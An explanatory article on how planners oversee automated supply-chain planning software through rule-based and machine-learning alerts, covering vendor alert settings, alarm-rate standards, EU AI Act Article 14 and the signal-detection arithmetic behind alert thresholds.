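# How people oversee automated planning systems through machine-learning alerts

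## Planners, planning software and machine-learning alerts

A planning system is software that produces a plan, schedule, order proposal or forecast without a person working out each item. Supermarket chains use this software to decide how many cases of each product go to each store, and factories use it to decide which components to buy and when to start each job. The planner is the person responsible for the result, such as a buyer in charge of dairy orders for forty stores. Where the software handles routine items, most of the plan goes through unread, and the planner works on the items that a rule or a machine-learning model has flagged.

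Automated planning systems can make too many decisions for people to check one by one. At the British supermarket chain Morrisons, software from the vendor Blue Yonder automates more than 13 million ordering decisions a day across 491 stores, or over 26,000 per store, according to a company figure reported in Chain Store Age, a retail trade magazine. How well a person can oversee such a plan therefore depends on which items they see and what they do with them.

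### A planner's day

Grocery planners start the day with orders that software proposed overnight. *The secret to smarter fresh-food replenishment*, by the consultancy McKinsey, describes systems that generate order proposals for a retailer's entire range every 24 hours. *Replenishment Workbench*, by the German business software maker SAP, documents a worklist that includes exceptions and the order proposals that the software could not release automatically. The planner can correct, split or lock a proposal, or write a new one, before the orders go to the purchasing system. An override is a planner's change to, or rejection of, what the system proposed. For example, a planner might cut an order from twenty-four cases of strawberries to twelve after hearing that the town fair is off.

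Planners override only a small share of automated forecasts, but those overrides add up to a large number. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million forecasts for 2019 at a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day, in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*. Planners adjusted roughly 5% of them, or about 1.5 million, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, KLU's university summary of the study. Only half of the adjustments improved the forecast.

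In a factory, by contrast, much of the planner's work concerns orders that already exist. The usual method is material requirements planning (MRP), which works back from the demand for finished goods to the dates and quantities of their parts. Suppose a purchase order for gearboxes is due on the 20th and a customer moves the assembly date up to the 16th. Under the procedure in SAP's *Rescheduling Check*, the software finds that the existing order could cover the need and displays the message "Bring process forward" with a new date. If the customer had cancelled instead, the software would have looked for a later use for the gearboxes and displayed a message to postpone the order, or to cancel it if there was no later use. The planner then has to find out whether the supplier can make the change.

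Without such software, people do all of this by hand. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes supermarket staff who extract sales data weekly or monthly, work out quantities in spreadsheets and often discover a problem only after it has left a shelf empty. The paper uses this description to argue for its own automated replacement. The proposed system uses management by consent, in which the system acts only after a person approves, so no supplier order is final until a manager has validated it. Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person steps in. For example, the nightly milk order goes out at six o'clock unless the planner stops it. One worklist can combine the two, with routine orders sent automatically and doubtful ones held for approval.

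### Plan, prediction and alert

A plan is a set of actions to take, a prediction is a claim about what will happen, and an alert is a message, sent by a rule or model, that an item in the plan may need a person's attention. People often confuse them because one program may produce all three. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) distinguish them in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales. They explain that a forecast does not determine a purchase quantity, because that decision also depends on lead times, stock on hand, expiry dates, service policies and capacity.

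A wrong forecast can still lead to the right plan, as an invented example shows. A store expects to sell 40 pots of yoghurt before the next delivery, has 25 and wants 5 in reserve. It needs 20 more, and yoghurt comes in cases of 12, so the plan is to order two cases. If demand turns out to be 36 or 43 pots, two cases is still the right order, and an alert about the forecast error would have wasted the planner's time.

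*From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) describes a fuller case from a consumer-goods manufacturer. The approved plan had projected service above its 95% target. Five days into the month, orders and till sales in one region were running more than 5% above plan, while outside signals suggested a competitor's stockout and an unplanned promotion. The software predicted a probability of over 80% that service would fall below target within two weeks. It then sent planners an alert recommending that they move 1,000 units from a central warehouse, which they were free to refuse. The article uses the case to present its own architecture, and a single success doesn't show how often the same software would raise false alarms.

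### Fixed rules and learned alerts

An exception message is a rule-based alert that a planning system issues when an item falls outside a set tolerance, for example because its delivery date is too late. *Exception messages*, documentation from Infor, another business-software vendor, describes a type of message for which a tolerance of 3 days means that the planner sees only supply more than 3 days in the past. The rule fully explains the alert, so anyone with the order and a calendar can check whether the alert is correct.

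A learned alert starts from a model that developers have trained on past items and their outcomes. For a delivery due next week, the model might use the supplier's record, the route and the season to estimate a 70% probability that it will be late. The threshold is the score above which a prediction becomes an alert. If the threshold is 60%, this delivery appears on the planner's list. Checking the 70% estimate takes many deliveries, because a single on-time arrival would not prove it wrong. If the estimate is accurate, about 70 of every 100 deliveries with this score should be late.

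The score can also become less reliable over time. If the company changes its carriers, the old pattern of delays may no longer hold, but the number on the screen looks as exact as before. Fixed tolerances go out of date too, but their alerts still report a fact, such as an order being four days late. Kazemzadeh and Naderi deal with the problem by attaching a status to each estimate of uncertainty, so that a planner can see whether it is available, poorly supported, stale or withheld. It is harder to give reasons for a score. Bandara and colleagues want every exception alert to include the threshold or condition that triggered it, which is easy for a rule, but a model may combine dozens of inputs. A list of the most influential inputs shows which ones the score depended on, and these may not be what is delaying the lorry.

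In an invented example, the system proposes 10,000 order lines in one night, and 100 of them have a real problem, such as a quantity that will leave a shelf empty. The base rate, the share of all items that have a real problem, is 1%. The model raises 200 alerts. Sixty are hits, which point to a real problem, and the other 140 are false alarms, which don't. The 40 problem order lines that get no alert are misses. Precision, the share of alerts that are hits, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. A lower threshold would catch more of the problems but also add more false alarms.

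Several terms describe how the planner responds to this list. Compliance means acting on an alert, as when the planner opens a flagged order and checks it. Reliance means assuming all is well when there is no alert, as when the planner leaves the other 9,800 lines alone, including the forty misses. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. For example, the planner might let an ice-cream order through although the store manager has written that the freezer is broken. The bias also occurs outside planning. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment with 181 recruiters in which those with better AI advice judged applications less accurately. Alert fatigue means responding less to alerts after seeing many, most of them unhelpful. A planner who read every late-delivery message in January may close them unread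 by March. One response is an attention budget, which limits how many alerts a person may be sent in a period. A company might cap the list at forty a morning.

### Four points at which a warning can fail

A planner may get no warning that a supplier is about to deliver only half of an order of infant formula. Sometimes this is deliberate. SAP lets a company set a period within which the software creates no exception message, even if a rescheduling proposal exists, so that the planner does not face too many messages. The planner also gets no warning if a model's score falls just below the threshold, and may get none if a data feed breaks. All of these cases look the same to the planner.

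A message can also exist without the planner seeing it. In a 2012 post on SAP Community, a consultant remarked that almost everybody used one screen, the current list of stock and requirements, while few opened the lists that save the results of the last planning run. This was an impression, not a measurement. SAP's support note *MD04* covers materials for which the stock and requirements screen does not show certain rescheduling messages, including "Reschedule in" and "Cancel process". A planner who used only that screen would miss those messages, however carefully they read it.

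When people talk about ignored warnings, they usually mean that someone dismissed them. RELEX, a vendor of retail planning software, calls an unmanageable number of exceptions one of the most common problems, and notes that a single shop can easily have hundreds of products with a zero balance. A planner who dismisses most of these may be acting sensibly. If nine in ten alerts of one type have needed no action, closing the next one unread saves time on average, though it is a mistake in a case like the infant formula.

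A planner who accepts a warning may still respond to it wrongly. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that recorded sales can fall because customers want less or because there was no stock to sell. A planner who reads an alert about falling sales as weak demand will cut the next order, which prolongs the shortage if the real cause was an empty shelf. KLU reports that planners at the European grocer tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the software had already taken into account.

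A log of alerts and responses captures some of these failures better than others. It records dismissals, and researchers can use later sales data to judge the planners' responses. It may not show whether anyone read an alert that the planner left untouched. It has no record of a warning that the system never issued, and people discover that failure, if at all, through a stockout weeks later. A company that measures oversight by the share of alerts its planners have closed therefore misses cases where the system should have issued an alert but didn't.

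### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Planners need skill to dismiss the right alerts and respond well to the others, and automation changes how people acquire that skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this difficulty, with examples from chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

The argument begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Mostly, the operator checks that the automatic system is working and takes over when it is not.

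Automation takes away the practice that operators need to take over from it. People retrieve knowledge well when they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator in manual control also has a mental picture of the plant's current state and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that such operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form this picture. Someone called in by an alarm has to act without it. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than average. She added that the first generation of automated plants might depend on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have.

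Watching the system is no easier. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A more serious problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person can, yet asks a person to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the outcome seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had thought inadequate.

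She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, and computers whose decision methods and speed the operator can follow, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient.

Not all of this applies in an office. A planner has hours where a pilot has seconds, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. Manual skills also hardly matter in replenishment. But a planner who has never set an order by hand gets little feedback on what a good one looks like, and receives mainly the cases that the software could not settle, such as a new product, a bankrupt supplier or a promotion with no precedent. The checking problem applies in full, since nobody can recompute 10,000 order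 lines in a morning. Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and did not test any of this on planners. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, later used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persist. A further review, published in 2017, is titled *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

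### Kinds of evidence

Product documentation and standards establish what a screen can display and what a rule requires, but not how planners behave when using the screen. Theory and simulation show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many false alarms a given base rate will produce, so their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about people.

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher controls the task and knows which items are wrong. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people improved on a language model's order recommendations by reacting to demand shifts and lost orders, some of which the model had failed to detect. However, experiments can differ from the real job, since participants may not be planners and problems may occur far more often than they do at work.

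Workplace records show how planners manage real stock, but they are hard to interpret. *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008) compared planners' decisions with the system's proposals and found that planners largely neglected the proposals, and did so more when the problem was complex. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, with data on 19,417 item–store combinations, found that store managers consistently moved orders from peak to quieter days. The managers may have been stubborn, or they may have been sensibly allowing for costs that the software leaves out. Planners also choose which items to change, so the changed and unchanged items differ from the start.

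A field experiment avoids that selection when the researcher, not the planner, decides where people may intervene. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which human intervention helped most when time horizons were long and uncertainty was low. Such experiments are expensive, and each reflects the products and staff of the firms that agreed to take part. Hospitals and control rooms have records of people handling large numbers of alerts, which are useful for studying fatigue and dismissal. However, a nurse's alarm differs from an alert about a late pallet in urgency, base rate and the consequences of a miss, so the rates from a ward do not transfer to a planning office.

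## How an alert reaches a planner: product documentation, standards and law

Suppose a factory that makes water pumps has 400 shaft seals on order. The supplier has promised them for Tuesday the 12th, and assembly starts on Friday the 15th. A model trained on past deliveries estimates a 70% chance that the seals will arrive after the 15th. The planner still has time to act, provided that the estimate triggers an alert, the alert reaches the right person and that person can do something about it. Each step depends on a setting that someone chose earlier, often with other parts in mind. Software makers' manuals describe these settings in detail, but not how well they work in practice.

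### Which items the software watches

Someone first has to tell the software what to watch. The business-software company Oracle explains in the guide to its Advanced Planning and Scheduling products that the engine raises exceptions only for items and resources that have an exception set, a named group of thresholds and time limits. If a colleague creates a new part number for the seals without assigning an exception set, the engine will never report a shortage of them. A user who wants a message about almost any surplus needs to set the excess quantity to 1, because 0 turns the message off.

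In Oracle's older MRP software, the workflow that sends messages to people also checks after each planning run whether someone has marked the plan as "production", and it stops if nobody has. This keeps messages about trial plans out of people's inboxes, but it also blocks messages about live plans that nobody has marked. Other products let individual users choose what to follow. *Creating insight watchlist*, from Amazon Web Services, describes lists that users build to track projected stockouts and surpluses.

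### Fixed tolerances and learned scores

A fixed rule that compares the promised date for the seals with the assembly date produces no message, because there are three days to spare. It reacts only when the supplier changes the date or the 12th passes without a delivery. A learned model can raise an alert a week earlier because it uses the supplier's record, but about three in ten of its alerts at this score will be false alarms.

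Most rules come with a tolerance. Infor's *Exception Message Types by Planner (cprao1110m000)* describes tolerances that a company can set for each planner and message type. With a maximum inventory of 50 and a tolerance of 10%, a message appears only when projected stock exceeds 55. Date tolerances are in working days. If the factory needs an order by Monday 10 April and the tolerance is two days, the planner gets a message only if the order will finish after the 12th. A wider tolerance keeps trivial delays off the list but also hides real ones. The same tolerance also applies to every item the planner handles, from a seal that can stop an assembly line to a seal for the spare-parts shelf.

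Infor also lets a company set a minimum standard cost, and items below it produce no message of that type. This saves planners time on cheap items such as screws and labels. But if the seals cost €2 each and the minimum is €50, the planner will get no warning that the seals are about to stop the production of pumps worth €900.

SAP's rescheduling check looks for existing orders to bring forward only within a period that the company sets for a plant or a group of materials. When material runs short, the software usually proposes a new order. If the period is too short, the planner may see a proposal to buy a second batch when the supplier could have sent the first one sooner.

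Some products combine a learned estimate with a fixed tolerance. An AWS blog post on the AWS Supply Chain software describes a model that estimates lead times, the gap between placing an order and receiving it. The software recommends a new estimate when the deviation exceeds a range that the user has set in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values vary around their average. Suppose the seals take 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days. A tolerance of two standard deviations hides any delay of up to 4 days. For an erratic supplier with a standard deviation of 6 days, the same setting hides delays of up to 12 days. If the company calculates the standard deviation separately for each supplier, the least reliable suppliers are allowed the longest delays before the software recommends a change. A tolerance set in days avoids this but produces frequent messages about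 the erratic supplier.

A company must also decide whether to filter messages before or after the software creates them. Oracle's filters stop the engine from creating unwanted messages, which saves computing time, but nobody can look those messages up later. A saved query hides messages from one planner's view but leaves them in the system, so after a stockout the company can still count the warnings that the query hid.

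### Ranking and routing

If an alert about the seals passes the filters, it joins a queue. Infor gives each type of message a default priority from 1, the highest, to 100. Oracle lists groups of messages by their typical importance, with late orders above recommendations. Amazon Connect Decisions, a newer product that AWS (2026) announced in April 2026, ranks alerts by the financial impact that the company has assigned to each type, according to AWS's *Configuring Insights*. Ranking by type is easy to set up, but a shortage that will cost €200 can get the same rank as one that will cost €20,000. A formula that estimates the loss for each item would separate them.

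Caps on alerts shorten the queue but can remove serious ones. If a company sets Infor's maximum to ten, the software stores only the first ten messages of that type for an item and discards the eleventh, even if it is the most serious. Infor exempts messages about failures of the planning run itself. SAP's *Creation of Exception Messages* describes software that instead stores only the most important messages when several concern the same order or requirement. The planner may then fix the problem on the screen without knowing there was another.

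The alert also needs a recipient. Oracle's MRP workflow looks for a planner by plan, site and item. In its simplest process, the workflow ends if it finds no planner, and nobody receives the message. For a purchase order, such as the one for the seals, it next looks for a buyer and then for a contact at the supplier. A planner who receives the message can choose "Proceed", which passes it to the buyer, or "Stop", which ends the process. The buyer has the same choice, so either of them can stop a warning about the seals before it reaches the supplier.

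Names in the item records also go out of date. If nobody updates the record after a planner leaves, the alert may go to an account that no one reads. Infor uses a general set of message types for items with no planner, so a warning can exist without being assigned to anyone.

### Evidence and reply

The planner needs enough information to judge the alert. Oracle gives the example of a customer order for 100 units due on 25 January. Fifty will arrive on the 23rd, 20 on the 25th and 30 on the 27th. The software reports the order as two days late. If the company has turned on a setting for partial completion, the software also shows that 70 units will arrive on time. A planner who sees only that the order is two days late might pay to speed up all 100 units, when only 30 are late.

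A late order may also result from another problem, so Oracle lets the planner open the related exceptions and trace the delay to a shortage of material, machine time or transport. Sometimes the cause is a data error, as when goods have arrived but nobody has recorded them. *MRP Exception-Response Framework* (Opara, 2026) proposes a procedure for production schedulers that includes checks for such errors. Its worked example uses synthetic data, so it illustrates the steps but does not test them in a factory.

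For the seals, a useful screen would show the 70% estimate, the supplier's recent deliveries, the age of the data and the proposed change. In Connect Decisions, written guidelines shape the analysis of causes and the recommended actions. AWS advises users to check the detection rules by reading a plain-language explanation instead of the database query that implements them. This makes the rules accessible to planners, but a planner who reads only the explanation won't see any differences between it and the query.

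The replies available to a planner matter as much as the evidence. When a planner has to decide on an order in Oracle's workflow, the only choices are "Reschedule" and "Do Not Reschedule". A planner who would rather have 150 seals flown in on the 13th and leave the rest on the lorry may choose "Do Not Reschedule" and arrange the flight by phone. The record then shows a rejected alert, although the planner believed the warning and acted on it. A "modify" button with a field for the new quantity and date would avoid this. An option to postpone is also useful, for example when the supplier has promised an answer by noon, but the alert has to come back at a set time. Otherwise the planner may forget it, which has the same result as rejecting it.

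### If nobody answers

Suppose the planner is ill on the morning the alert arrives. The software has proposed an emergency order for seals from a second supplier, which would add €900 to the cost. If no one replies, the system takes its default action.

According to AWS's *Configuring Action Settings*, Connect Decisions can create, update or cancel purchase orders in a company's main business software, but all three functions are off by default. Even after the company turns them on, the software acts only when someone accepts the specific recommendation, which makes this management by consent. If nobody accepts it, the factory avoids an order it may not need, but assembly stops if the seals are late.

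Microsoft's *Firm planned orders* describes an option that lets orders go out without a planner's approval. Firming turns a planned order into an actual purchase, transfer or production order. A planner can do this by hand, or the company can set a firming time fence, a number of days within which the software firms orders automatically during a planning run. With a seven-day fence, the emergency order would go out this week even if nobody had looked at it. This is management by exception, and a company can turn it off by setting all the relevant fences to 0.

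A rough comparison of expected costs helps to choose between the two. If a stopped assembly line would cost €20,000, a 70% chance of a stop means an expected loss of €14,000. The emergency order costs €900, so sending it by default is cheaper on average, assuming that the second supplier delivers on time. It would remain cheaper as long as the chance of a stop was above 4.5% (€900 divided by €20,000). The answer changes for an order that could leave the company with six months of unsaleable stock. It also depends on whether someone can cancel the action the next day. A single default will therefore be wrong for some orders.

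Microsoft also offers automatic firming by query, which releases every planned order that matches a filter. It warns that careless use can create huge numbers of unwanted orders, and tells users to preview the list first. For a recurring job, however, the preview covers only the orders that exist at the time of the preview.

A company may also wrongly believe that it has an automatic default. Microsoft's software firms planned purchase orders automatically only for items with a vendor on record, and it skips automatic firming when someone starts the planning run from certain pages. Microsoft's two planning engines also measure the fence differently. Suppose a factory needs a part in 15 days and the supplier takes 10, so the order must go out in 5 days. With a seven-day fence, the newer engine firms the order now because it counts to the order date. The older engine counts to the date of the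 requirement, so it firms the order in eight days, three days too late. Microsoft advises users of the older engine to add the lead time to the fence.

When a company combines consent and exception by holding only flagged orders for approval, an alert changes what happens to an order if nobody responds. If a model wrongly flags a normal milk order and nobody replies, the false alarm leaves the shelf empty. Researchers have tested in experiments how well people supervise under consent and under exception.

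### Escalation and records

Escalation passes an unanswered alert to someone else. Opara's framework includes suggested response times, a record of who owns each action and a series of time-triggered escalation steps. Oracle's fallbacks for purchase orders, by contrast, apply when the software finds no planner. If it finds one who is on holiday, the standard steps include no timer to pass the message on, although a company can add its own steps.

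The time limits have to fit the problem. If the second supplier needs four working days, the emergency order for the seals must go out by Monday the 11th. An escalation that reaches a manager on Tuesday is too late. The fixed rule is also too late in this case, because it reacts only after the 12th has passed without a delivery.

Finally, the system records what happened. Microsoft keeps a firming history for each order, and Oracle can list exceptions with and without action taken. But "no action taken" doesn't show whether anyone read the alert. A better log would record when the planner opened the alert, what the screen showed, how they responded and why. For machine-learning alerts, it would also keep the model version, the threshold and the scores of items that fell below the threshold. Without those scores, nobody can later check whether a lower threshold would have caught a missed shortage.

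### Levels of automation

Designers often describe such workflows with a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Its scale for decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 8 it informs the person only on request. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

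Connect Decisions is at level 5 because it waits for approval. Microsoft's automatic firming is close to level 6 if the planner checks the proposals before each run, and closer to level 8 if the planner finds out about an order only by opening its history. In both products, the software also gathers the data and works out the plan with little help. Filters and thresholds determine what appears on the screen almost fully automatically, so a planner who approves every order shown there, a final step at level 5, may seem to have more control than they do.

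Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation according to their effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, goes further and requires an active role for users at every level, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. The researcher David Kaber has proposed that models based on these levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. In a reply, Jamieson and Skraaning discuss this proposal and agree that teamwork and trust deserve consideration alongside information processing. The levels help describe where a planning workflow leaves decisions to people, but they do not predict how many bad orders those people will catch.

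### Alarm standards

The most detailed rules on alerts come from the control rooms of refineries and chemical plants. The main documents are the International Society of Automation's ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the British industry guide EEMUA 191. They were not written for planning offices, but they deal with the same problem of one person receiving more messages than they can handle.

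ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as indicating a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", and ISA (2022) repeats the definition in its technical report on alarm monitoring. A plant therefore has to justify each alarm in a process called rationalisation. Engineers specify the point at which the alarm sounds, the consequence of ignoring it, the action the operator should take, its priority and its class. A message that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. Many planning messages would fail this test. For example, "Items with no activity", from Oracle's list, would qualify only if the company had decided what the planner should do about such items and by when.

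The standards also recommend limits on alarm rates. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives the following typical targets and the limits at which a plant should act.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
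| Low-priority alarms | About 80% | Under 50% |
| Medium-priority alarms | About 15% | Over 25% |
| High-priority alarms | About 5% | Over 15% |

The trade magazine Chemical Engineering notes that plants base such figures on the three documents, often copying them directly, and that many sites set their own action limits. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so the daily figures are 288 for two alarms per period and 432 for three. In another article, Emerson reports that under ISA-18.2, one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable and two is the most an operator can manage. The target of 288 is therefore an upper limit, and a comfortable rate would be about half that.

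These figures are based on how much one person can do. As alarms become more frequent, operators have less time to respond correctly to each. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly and if the alarms are simple. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes.

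Plants don't always follow the priority targets. In a dissertation comparing two companies with the standards, Hills found that they gave alarms high priority five to six times as often as the standards recommend. If the recommended share is 5%, then 25–30% of all alarms are high priority, and the label is little help in deciding which to deal with first. Hills also found that alarms that repeat very often distort the performance figures, so a plant has to repair or remove them before it can trust those figures.

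At two alarms per ten minutes, an operator would receive 96 in an eight-hour shift. A planner with 200 alerts a day would be well above the action limit. The comparison is loose, because planners can usually sort their alerts and leave some until the afternoon, but a single call to a supplier may take half an hour. A planning office would have to work out its own limit from the time its alerts take. The requirement to define a response for each alert is easier to apply to planning.

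### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Those who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

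Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. This is weaker than a duty to prevent the bias. A provider might try to meet it with training material and an on-screen notice, even if planners kept approving nearly everything. The article also sets no maximum number of alerts and no minimum precision. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

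Most software for ordering stock or scheduling production falls outside these rules, including the system that monitors the pump seals. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, or if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III covers some planning systems, such as software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, which could include a shift-scheduling tool. It also covers systems that dispatch ambulances or fire engines, and safety components in the running of road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people. Purely rule-based exception messages may not count as AI at all, since the Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules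 written by people.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Until the duties apply, there will be no enforcement decisions showing how much oversight Article 14 requires in practice.

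## Theory: why a good detector can still produce mostly false alarms

The AI Act sets no minimum precision for alerts. A single figure would be hard to apply, because precision depends on how common the problems are as well as on how good the model is. Suppose a wholesaler's planning system proposes 2,000 orders overnight, and 40 of them have a real problem, such as a quantity ten times too large. The model catches 90% of the faulty orders (36) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,960 (98). The planner gets 134 alerts, and nearly three in four are false, a precision of 27% (36 out of 134).

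### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, explains this result. In its basic case, described in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020), a detector takes one measurement that includes random noise and decides whether a signal is present. For the wholesaler, the signal is a real problem and the measurement is the model's score.

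Faulty orders tend to score higher than sound ones, but the scores overlap. A correct order for a town's beer festival can look as odd as one with a typing error. The scores of sound orders form a bell curve, and those of faulty orders form another further to the right. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the score is useless. The larger d′ is, the less the curves overlap.

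Sensitivity can be worked out from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound orders that get an alert. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the wholesaler's model, z is 1.28 for the hit rate of 90% and −1.64 for the false-alarm rate of 5%, so d′ is about 2.9. A much weaker detector, with a d′ of 1 and its threshold midway between the peaks, would catch 69% of the problems and flag 31% of the sound orders.

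The threshold is a separate choice that trades misses against false alarms. The table shows four thresholds for the same model on the same night, assuming two bell curves of equal width.

| Sound orders flagged | Problems caught | Problems missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 2 | 196 | 16% |
| 5% | 36 | 4 | 98 | 27% |
| 1% | 29 | 11 | 20 | 59% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 23 | 2 | 89% |

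A company can therefore get 89% precision from this model only by missing more than half of the problems. To reduce misses and false alarms at the same time, it needs a higher d′, which usually means better data or a better model.

### Rare problems

Suppose the wholesaler repairs a faulty data feed, and the number of real problems falls from 40 a night to 4. The model still catches 90% of them, or 3.6 on average, and still flags 5% of the sound orders, or about 100. Precision falls to about 3.5%, though the model is unchanged. A manager who tracked only precision might conclude that the model had broken down.

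The arithmetic is simpler in odds. An alert multiplies the odds of a problem by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which for this model is 90 divided by 5, or 18. With 40 problems, the odds are 1 to 49 before an alert and 18 to 49 after it, so 27% of alerts are right. With 4 problems, the odds rise from 1 to 499 to 18 to 499, so only 3.5% are right. For half of the alerts to be right at this lower base rate, an alert would have to multiply the odds by 499. At the same hit rate, the model would have to flag fewer than 2 of every 1,000 sound orders.

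Crash warnings in cars have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) points out that crashes are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of crashes that were not going to happen. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007).

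Alerts can be informative even when most of them are false. On the night with 40 problems, the 1,866 orders without an alert include 4 faulty ones, or about 0.2%. A flagged order is more than 100 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one.

### A threshold based on costs

Whether 27% is good enough depends on how much a check costs and how much it saves. Let c be the cost of checking a sound order, and L the net loss that the planner avoids by checking a faulty one. Suppose a check takes €20 of the planner's time and a faulty order costs €1,000 if it goes through. Then c is €20 and L is €1,000 − €20 = €980.

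If an order has a probability p of being faulty, a check saves L with probability p and wastes c with probability 1 − p. It is worth making when pL is greater than (1 − p)c. The two sides are equal at the threshold p*:

p*L = (1 − p*)c, so p* = c/(c + L)

Here p* is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so the planner should check any order with more than a 2% chance of a problem. This applies a general rule for classifiers from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

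The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a planner who opens only alerts with at least a 20% chance of a problem treats a missed problem as four times as costly as an unnecessary check. At the wholesaler, a missed problem is 49 times as costly.

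Precision can be well above the 2% threshold, because the threshold applies to the weakest alert on the list, while precision is an average over all of them. When the wholesaler's model flags 5% of sound orders, its weakest alert has about a 3% chance of being right. When it flags 10%, the chance is about 1%. The best setting is between the two, at about 7%, where the model catches 37 problems and raises 141 false alarms, a precision of 21%.

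At that setting, wasted checks and missed problems cost €5,760 a night. The setting with 89% precision costs €22,580 because 23 faulty orders go through. On these figures, the cheapest setting produces nearly four false alarms for every hit.

### When planners answer fewer alerts

That calculation assumes the planner checks every alert. A planner who finds nothing wrong four times out of five may stop checking, and the calculated threshold would then catch fewer problems than a stricter one.

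Suppose, for illustration, that planners answer a share of alerts equal to the precision. When the model flags 5% of sound orders, they answer 27% of the alerts and catch about 10 of the 36 problems that it found. At 1%, the model finds only 29 problems, but planners answer 59% of the alerts and catch about 17. At 0.1%, they catch about 15. Under this assumption, a stricter threshold helps planners catch more problems up to a point, even though the model finds fewer.

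Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out this effect for weather warnings, starting with the fable. A response costs about $60 if six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his calls could then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming when about two in three calls had been false.

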